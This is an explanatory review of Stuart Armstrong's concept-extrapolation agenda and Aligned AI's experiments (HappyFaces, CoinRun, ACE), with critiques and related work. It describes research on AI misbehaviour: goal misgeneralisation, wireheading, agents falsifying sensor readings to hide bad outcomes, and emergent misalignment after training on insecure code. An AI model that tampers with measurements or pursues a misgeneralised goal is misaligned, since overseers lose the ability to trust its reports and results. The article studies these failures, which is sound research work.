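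The proposal has a different weakness. A third commenter pointed out that an AI searching for plans that pass a test of acceptability will tend to find plans that pass but violate a requirement nobody wrote down. In Armstrong's terms, the concept of "acceptable" has splintered in these cases. Shah's assistant faces a similar difficulty. Armstrong told AXRP that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is itself an extrapolation of the human concept of a "well-intentioned assistant" to superhuman AI.

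So an AI that acts in unfamiliar situations has to extend *some* concept correctly. That supports the claim that concept extrapolation is necessary, but not the stronger claim that human values must be extended to every possible future. In the same discussion, the researcher Wei Dai gave Shah some cases where that more ambitious project might be needed. For example, if someone threatens to simulate vast suffering unless you hand over your resources, how you should respond depends partly on how much simulated suffering matters compared with everything else. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values would help an AI there in a way that good intentions alone would not, but he considered such problems much less pressing than getting AIs to mean well.

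### Is it almost sufficient?

Armstrong defended the second half by arguing that human data about values will always be incomplete, but that an AI that extrapolates well can draw the right conclusions from it. Given some basic information about what people want, such an AI should stay aligned even as it becomes very powerful. On AXRP he connected this to a warning by Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, that at some point an AI's abilities may generalise to new situations much more easily than its goals do. Armstrong described a gain in ability as an improvement in the AI's world model. If the goals are revised whenever the world model improves, they need not fall behind the AI's abilities.

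Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as solving value extrapolation. If it means that the AI always draws the right conclusion about what people value, the claim is nearly true by definition. If it means having an algorithm that extends a goal sensibly, training must still produce a system that actually pursues the extended goal rather than another one it picked up along the way. This problem is called inner alignment. Armstrong listed progress on it among the things that would help his company, along with better methods for inspecting an AI's internal workings. The word "almost" in the claim allows for such further work, but rather a lot of it remains.

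It also leaves open whose values the AI should extend. Armstrong said the company aimed for a result acceptable to one given person and would generalise from there. A commenter pointed to theorems showing that no method of combining different people's preferences has all the properties one would want. Armstrong, who had written about these difficulties himself, thought combining preferences was much more feasible in practice. His method was to put everyone's utilities on a reasonable scale, add them and maximise the sum. He added that a low-impact AI would not need to combine people's values at all.

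A participant in the March session doubted that good extrapolation could compensate for poor data. In the participant's example, people train an AI on rooms that are empty except for a chessboard, tell it which rooms are better, and then release it into the world. They can't review everything it finds there or understand all the concepts it forms, and human values are fragile, in that leaving out a single one may be disastrous. Armstrong answered that an AI that knows values are fragile will be much more cautious. The participant then asked what a cautious AI would do. If it acts on the values it knows, it may violate others. If it waits to learn more, there may always be something it has missed, and caution doesn't determine when it has learned enough.

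### What was new about it

Several readers of the announcement wanted to know what had changed. One, who had followed Armstrong's work for years, voted the post down because it suggested a breakthrough without describing one. This reader would happily have supported a company built on promising ideas, but objected to the claim that it knew how to build aligned AI by a method that people had long disputed. Armstrong replied that the problem was central, so any progress on it was progress on alignment in general, and that success in finding key concepts suggested that more would follow. This explains why he chose the problem, but he didn't name a result, which is what the readers had asked about.

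The problem itself attracted less scepticism. Larsen and Lifland's 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, has a section on Aligned AI and Armstrong that introduces the problem as "one of the key problems in AI safety".

Another reader thought the idea repeated Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more self-control. Armstrong answered that Yudkowsky extrapolates the *person*, by first defining an idealised human and then deriving the values from that. He had criticised this approach because the idealisation might drift into a bad state and stay there. His own proposal extrapolates *concepts* from one model to another, and one can begin without knowing any psychology, or even that humans exist.

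The difference is real for a robot that sorts cubes and eggs, but it shrinks when the concept is a human value with several plausible extensions. Armstrong said on AXRP that an AI might, for example, choose between them using idealised human feedback, with people's own views determining what counts as idealised, or using people's preferences about their preferences. Both methods bring back something like Yudkowsky's idealised person, though at a later stage and in a smaller role.

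Armstrong had also argued that the task must be feasible because people do it. His favourite example was the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which follow fairly directly from the phrase but contradict what its writers intended. A commenter replied that people extend their values reasonably well while they live among many others of similar power and benefit from cooperating with them. Nobody knows how well they would do without those constraints, and a powerful AI might not have them. Armstrong said he put little weight on the human example except as something to investigate, and wondered whether one could reproduce the social conditions for an AI. The example is also weak because people today judge the extension a success by the values that resulted from it.

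### How anyone would know it had worked

One commenter asked how Armstrong would recognise a solution. If the test is that the AI's behaviour turns out well by human standards, then "solving value extrapolation" is just another name for solving alignment. Armstrong said that the evidence would have to come from understanding the algorithm and proving theorems about it, not only from watching what it does. Asked what the algorithm should look like inside, he compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know that it had solved the moon landing. NASA could point to the parts it had already mastered, such as reaching the moon and reconnecting the modules, and to a well-tested model of the rest. He suggested that people could be similarly confident about value extrapolation if:

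- it worked wherever they could test it completely, for instance when an AI ran a school from a list of human moral principles;
- it worked on the testable parts of more complicated situations;
- they had models of how it behaves in extreme situations, and strong theoretical arguments that the models were correct;
- they had a much better theoretical understanding of it;
- they had tried hard to break it and failed;
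- they had looked inside the AI in certain places and found what they expected.

The commenter replied that alignment researchers were already trying to achieve most of this. In the commenter's view, only the theoretical items would be new, and they seemed about as hard as understanding how machine learning generalises. Without criteria for the algorithm's internals, the agenda excited the commenter less than other theoretical ones. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel.

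The comparison with NASA fails in an important respect, because everyone in 1968 knew what it meant to land on the moon. Armstrong acknowledged on AXRP that whether a concept has extended "well" depends on human values, which must themselves be extended. Researchers could therefore satisfy every item on the list for familiar cases and still disagree about what would count as success in an unfamiliar one.

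### Why values should not reverse

In his AXRP interview, recorded after the company had published its first image benchmark, Armstrong had to explain how an AI would choose among possible extensions. Daniel Filan's test case was a wish for a high bank balance that becomes a wish for a low one when the blockchain reaches a certain length. The blockchain reaches a record length almost every day, so an AI that couldn't handle this would be in constant trouble. Filan contrasted this with another unprecedented event, everyone's consciousness being switched off. An AI should ignore the new blockchain length but treat the loss of consciousness as a catastrophe, so it can't follow a general rule of either ignoring new features or worrying about them.

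Armstrong first suggested combining the candidates conservatively, for instance by adding their logarithms, which gives diminishing returns to each. He called this a placeholder for a full method. The approach works when the values can coexist. Nobody knows exactly how to weigh liberty against freedom from pain, but a wide range of weightings would produce very good worlds. Even a paperclip-maximizing AI and people who want to flourish can reach a compromise. But if one candidate scores the bank balance as U, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its opposite scores it as 1 − U, the sum log U + log(1 − U) is greatest at U = ½, so the AI would aim for a mediocre balance that is best under neither candidate.

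He then suggested that odd extensions would cancel out, because for every candidate in which a value suddenly reverses, there is another in which it suddenly doubles, and no reason to prefer either. To illustrate how people reason this way about remote consequences, Armstrong waved his arm while holding a mug and said the movement might cause a tsunami in three years or might prevent one. Filan objected that if one candidate values human happiness tomorrow as much as today, and another gives it an equal negative value, their average is zero, and the AI would stop caring about anything. Armstrong replied that if people have always valued human life about the same, the departures to compare are "no longer valued" and "valued twice as much", and these cancel.

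A small calculation shows how much the choice of candidates matters. Suppose happiness is worth v today and the AI gives equal weight to each candidate for tomorrow.

| What the candidates say happiness is worth tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|
| v and −v | 0 |
| v, 0 and 2v | v |
| v, −v and 2v | ⅔v |
| v, −v and 3v | v |

The first row is Filan's objection and the second is Armstrong's reply. The third adds a doubling to Filan's reversal, but the two don't fully cancel. Restoring the original value requires pairing the reversal with a tripling. Averaging gives the right answer only if someone has already chosen "no change" as the centre around which the departures balance.

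Filan made the same point when he asked how a program would know which departures were equally likely. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, the puzzle of why past regularities should continue. Filan answered that the usual remedy for that problem is a prior, an initial weighting of the possibilities. Armstrong offered three sources for such a prior.

The first was simplicity, since a value that reverses takes longer to describe. He was right not to want to rely on this much, because adding "until the blockchain reaches a certain length" makes the description only slightly longer. The second was people's other values. Hardly any of them reverse for no reason, so it would be surprising if one did. This is better evidence, but using it requires an AI to judge what counts as a reason. Parents who want a child to obey them at five may want the same child to defy them at twenty-five,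 so the AI must be able to tell that the child's growing up is a reason for a value to reverse and that a longer blockchain is not.

The third source was meta-preferences. If you asked people whether they wanted their values to reverse when the blockchain grows, nearly all would say no. Armstrong recognised that his own impossibility theorem applies here, so someone must first assume how people's statements relate to their values. Given that assumption, this is the strongest of his answers, because it uses information about what people care about, not just the shape of a rule. But meta-preferences work best for reversals that somebody has thought of and can describe. Filan noted that nobody can show people a fully detailed world with a longer blockchain, because simulating one would mean solving hard computational problems. The meta-preferences will also need extending when the world changes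 enough.

Filan pressed Armstrong on how to write any of this as code. Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate on simplicity, absence of random reversals and agreement with estimated meta-preferences, and choosing the one with the best overall score. He was willing to add some criteria by hand. For instance, he gave 40% odds that a formula could identify wireheading without referring to human values, and said he would include it in the definition of value extrapolation if he found it. This is a reasonable way to engineer a system, and one can test the results. As Armstrong said, the system also depends on the programmers' values, because they choose the criteria and weights.

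### Finding the right candidate

Armstrong thought people worried too much about this choice. Many assumed his company relied on asking humans to settle ambiguities, which he called a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than people. He thought it was harder to get the right extension among the candidates in the first place. Most machine-learning systems produce only one candidate, and ensembles, which are groups of models trained on the same data, produce a few more. Bayesian methods consider a huge number, but they start with a prior over all of them, which he considered "a bit of a cheat".

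An AI trained on videos of happy people could fit its training perfectly by filling the universe with such videos. In the March session, Armstrong explained that the AI would be safer if it suspected that people might have meant real happiness, and if it pursued both goals. He told Filan that getting this far would solve most of the problem, because the AI could then act conservatively or someone could tell it which goal was right. He was optimistic that it would get that far because a good world model already contains people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, and the videos fit them far better than they fit stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

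Filan answered that the AI would still have to filter out the crazy extensions, and Armstrong agreed that a choice between just two was a simplification. A program can easily list every possible extension of a goal, including the right one. Producing a short list that includes the right one is harder, because it requires deciding which extensions are worth considering. That is still the problem of choosing an extension, but at an earlier stage, where a human supervisor is less likely to see it. Armstrong had found one partial answer in his work with images. Unlabelled examples can show which features occur separately in the world, so the AI can concentrate on the extensions that disagree about those features.

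## Experiments and what followed them (2022–2026)

Aligned AI's first experiments tested whether unlabelled images could reveal the different goals that fit the same training data. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, introduced the problem with an apocryphal story about a Pentagon project to detect camouflaged tanks. In the story, researchers photographed tanks in the forest on sunny days and the empty forest on overcast days, so their system could classify every photograph correctly by recognising the weather. Even an unlabelled photograph of a tank on an overcast day would show that tanks and sunshine don't always go together.

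### HappyFaces

In 2022 the company published a test of this kind, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Its HappyFaces dataset contains photographs of faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed across them. In the labelled photographs, "HAPPY" always appears on smiling faces and "SAD" on unsmiling ones. The unlabelled photographs include all four combinations of word and expression. An algorithm has to learn two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, without being told which combination each unlabelled photograph shows.

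A classifier that reads the word has learned the wrong goal if the designers want to detect emotions, but the right one if they want to extract text. The reverse is true of a classifier that looks at mouths. An algorithm that has learned both classifiers can show a person a smiling face marked "SAD" and ask for the label. It can then use the answer to label every such photograph, so it doesn't need to ask about each one.

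The mix rate is the proportion of unlabelled photographs in which the word and the expression conflict. The lower the rate, the fewer clues the algorithm has. The benchmark scores both classifiers on photographs divided equally among the four combinations of word and expression, and a score of 0.75 is close to chance. An algorithm that gets the matching half right and guesses on the conflicting half scores ½ + ¼ = 0.75. An algorithm whose two classifiers both learn to read the word also scores 0.75, because it averages 1.0 on words and 0.5 on expressions.

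Aligned AI's own method, still unpublished, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. The company presented these as the best results so far. It compared its method with DivDis, which *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) had introduced to handle the same kind of ambiguity.

Suppose every training image shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must label these images correctly. It also penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled images, which measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's. One head may then learn to recognise animals and another backgrounds. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree completely while using the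 same features. Finally, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the most accurate head.

This penalty explains why DivDis tends to do best at a mix rate of about 50%. If half the faces smile, half the images carry the word "HAPPY" and the two are independent, word and expression conflict half the time. At a mix rate of 10%, nine out of ten smiling faces appear with "HAPPY". The correct classifiers for word and expression then share about 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1, and DivDis penalises them for it.

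Koen Holtman, who had earlier questioned Armstrong's definition of splintering, thought the benchmark was really about clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups. One could sort the photographs into four clusters and use the labels to identify the two that match the training data, A (happy) and B (sad). If C and D are the other two, one classifier counts A and C as happy, and the other counts A and D. Holtman didn't expect this crude version to win, because the first step ignores the labels, but he thought a specialised clustering algorithm might.

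Holtman also questioned a rule against using one's own knowledge of the features, for instance by cropping the photographs to separate the word from the face. That would be cheating on a benchmark, he argued, but a customer buying a safety product would want its engineers to use everything they knew. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of a tool that monitors a deployed AI and helps its engineers when features splinter unexpectedly. Holtman accepted this framing. It answers his point about engineering knowledge, but such a tool could still be doing clustering. HappyFaces also has only two features to separate, and its designers knew both in advance.

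### CoinRun

The company next tested an agent in a simple video game, as described in *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin, which is always at the far right in the training levels. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had used the same game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where agents learned to run to the right-hand end and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere.

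This is goal misgeneralisation, an agent's competent pursuit of a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Armstrong and colleagues took their formal definition from that earlier work. Let R be the intended reward, R′ another reward, E the training environments and E′ the new ones. Write π for the agent's policy, and π^R for a policy that maximises R. The agent misgeneralises if, for some R′:

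in E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ ≉ π^R

In CoinRun, R is "get the coin" and R′ is "reach the right-hand end". The two goals are equivalent in training but differ when the coin is moved.

The standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The researchers then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. They compared it with a policy that only moves or jumps right, which often picks up the coin by accident.

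Their own agent used the proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After the same kind of training, it explored 50 of the new levels, moving mainly right, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person supplied one bit of information by choosing between two images, each typical of a high score under one of the candidates. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

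| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the move-right policy |
|---|---|---|
| Move-right policy | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, both candidate goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues described the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent (16.20 ÷ 3.63 ≈ 4.5). Subtracting the accidental successes is reasonable, but it leaves a small denominator. If the standard agent had scored one point higher, the ratio would have been 3.5. Without the subtraction, the success rate rose by about a fifth, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

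The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal had changed. In one level, both agents jump over the coin. The standard agent then keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin.

With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels would shift each score by only a few tenths of a point. But the researchers report no repeated training runs or error bars, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary if the agents were trained again. Also, only the ACE agent had extra practice in the new levels. Giving another agent the same practice with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward would have shown how much of the gain came from the better goal. The experiment covered one game, and outsiders could not inspect the algorithm. The paper's title calls the problem solved, and the researchers suggest in the conclusion that ACE "could scale to a full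 solution of goal misgeneralisation", which their results do not establish.

A simpler remedy for CoinRun is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents misgeneralised less as more training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, replicated the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them everywhere. But this remedy requires someone to think of the unusual cases and supply rewards for them, whereas ACE needed examples of the unusual cases but only one answer about what they were worth.

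### What these methods depend on

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), independent researchers Benoit, Jiang and colleagues studied how far learning by disagreement could be trusted. They tested DivDis and a rival method, D-BAT, which trains classifiers one after another and pushes each to disagree with the earlier ones on every unlabelled example. They did not test ACE, whose mechanism was still secret.

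Each method worked well only on a narrow range of unlabelled data, and outside that range accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Replacing the best combination of architecture and prior training with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made one architecture generalise correctly while another did no better than guessing, and other data that reversed the result. Searching for more than two classifiers didn't help meaningfully. These results count against Armstrong's hope that a short list of candidates would include the right one, because which candidates turn up depends on what a particular network learns easily.

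Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) described a mechanism for ACE that addresses the first of these problems. The user estimates the minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the two concepts conflict. Suppose this is 10% for HappyFaces and the algorithm looks at 100 photographs. It picks the five that its current classifiers rate most likely to be smiling faces marked "SAD", and the five they rate most likely to be unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". It then trains the classifiers to give those answers confidently, and leaves the other 90 alone. The required share starts at zero and rises during training, so early mistakes do less damage.

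Daniels and colleagues proved when the correct pair of classifiers gets the best possible score under each method.

| Method | What it requires on unlabelled examples | Mix rate at which the correct pair scores best |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent predictions | 50%, if each concept applies to half the examples |
| D-BAT | Disagreement on every example | 100% |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on a minimum share | Any rate, if the minimum is not set too high for either kind of conflict |

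The theorem is limited because a wrong pair of classifiers can get the same perfect score. Daniels and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers may learn to disagree about some unrelated feature while still fitting the labelled data.

They compared the three methods on six datasets in which the two concepts coincide completely in training, and ACE did best when the estimated minimum was correct and fairly close to the true rate. In Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, the labelled data contain some exceptions. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, ordinary training had an accuracy of 51.1%, DivDis 67.7%, and ACE 70.9% with its minimum set to 50%. The difference between DivDis and ACE is too small to rank them, given how much the results varied between runs. ACE was much better at learning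 the background as a second concept, with 90.7% against 72.9%. But with the minimum set to 10%, its accuracy on the worst combination fell to 53.9%.

So the method depends a good deal on the user's estimate. Daniels and colleagues suggested trying a range of values and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the fit. But they chose the cut-off for "noticeably" knowing the right answers, and left it to future work to check whether it transfers to other data.

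The test closest to Armstrong's original concerns used language models and dealt with measurement tampering, in which an AI agent falsifies its sensor readings to hide a bad outcome. The trusted examples contain only accurate measurements, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" coincide, as with the objects and detectors in his 2020 wireheading example. ACE had to tell real successes from faked ones in new, unlabelled examples. On one dataset it came within one point of the best specialised method. On the other it also beat the simpler methods, but not the best one.

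This is promising because ACE worked without the separate sensor readings that the specialised method relies on. But it had two other kinds of help. About 10% of the apparent successes were fake, which suited the 10% minimum the researchers had set. They also gave ACE the information that tampering happens only when the outcome is bad, which identifies the intended one of its two classifiers without human feedback. The models were small even for 2025, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Aligned AI partly funded the study, which Armstrong and Gorman co-wrote.

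### A different approach to the same failure

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried to prevent goal misgeneralisation by changing which situations an agent trains on. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most a thousandth of the available reward on average. Training that ends within a thousandth of the optimum can therefore produce this mouse, which will fail almost every time if the cheese is later placed elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

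Their remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, meaning its score falls furthest below the best possible. If a mouse ignores the cheese, moving the cheese raises the mouse's regret, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese. They proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its reward stays within the same margin of the optimum however the mix of levels changes.

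Practical versions of the method fell short of this ideal but usually helped. In the cheese game, ordinary training went wrong unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels, while every regret-based method succeeded when it was away from the corner in only 1%. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score from the best score reached so far, and good scores were too rare for this to work.

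The theorem is stronger than anything proved about ACE, but it assumes a reliable reward in exactly those levels where the two goals conflict. Armstrong was concerned with cases where nobody has supplied such a reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggested that future work could treat the true goal as uncertain in such cases, which would bring the two approaches closer together. Their review of other ways to reduce goal misgeneralisation covered describing tasks to agents in natural language and having agents ask an expert in unfamiliar situations, but not ACE.

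### The company and its work on language models

Aligned AI's commercial ambitions had meanwhile grown. Lev-Ram (2023) reported in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, a *Fortune* profile, that Gorman and her team were building an alternative to OpenAI, based on a model that learns "concepts that correspond to ours". Gorman said the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle. The profile included no customer names or results, so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of whether its methods worked in products.

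Armstrong and Gorman also worked on using language models to screen prompts for attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In 2025 they turned to a case of unexpected generalisation. Owain Evans and colleagues had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Armstrong and Gorman repeated the training. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, they suggested instead that the new training had damaged the controls OpenAI had added to the model, so that it went back to imitating text by people on the internet.

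To test this, Armstrong and Gorman asked the original and retrained models for their views on God, addressing each model as a believer in one of several religions. They also told the models to act drunk. They collected 100 responses from each model and had the original GPT-4o estimate how likely each response was to have come from a human. Overall, GPT-4o judged the retrained model's answers far more likely to be human. On the question about God, the difference was large for Christians, Muslims and Hindus, smaller for Buddhists, and not significant for Jedi, which they had included as a control.

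A researcher from the original study replied that Armstrong and Gorman had left out the most important comparison. The study had also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching. These models lost some coherence too, but misbehaved less. To support their explanation, Armstrong and Gorman would need to show that the model trained on ordinary insecure code had become more human-like than these controls. They agreed this was worth investigating, and had already acknowledged that their account did not explain why the model trained on secure code stayed aligned.

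Other findings also count against their explanation. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported the same effect in base models. These models have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so they have no such controls to lose. The questions had to resemble the coding prompts, because otherwise the base models answered in code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced the effect to a feature that represents a misaligned "persona". Armstrong and Gorman had doubted that any simple feature of this kind existed.

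### Testing generalisation in 2026

By 2026, researchers connected to the large AI laboratories were testing directly whether alignment training carries over to new situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working for the Anthropic Fellows Program, had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests are much broader than HappyFaces or CoinRun and involve the kind of model that people use. They measure whether good behaviour carries over to cases that people already know how to judge, whereas ACE tries to find the different goals that fit the training data.
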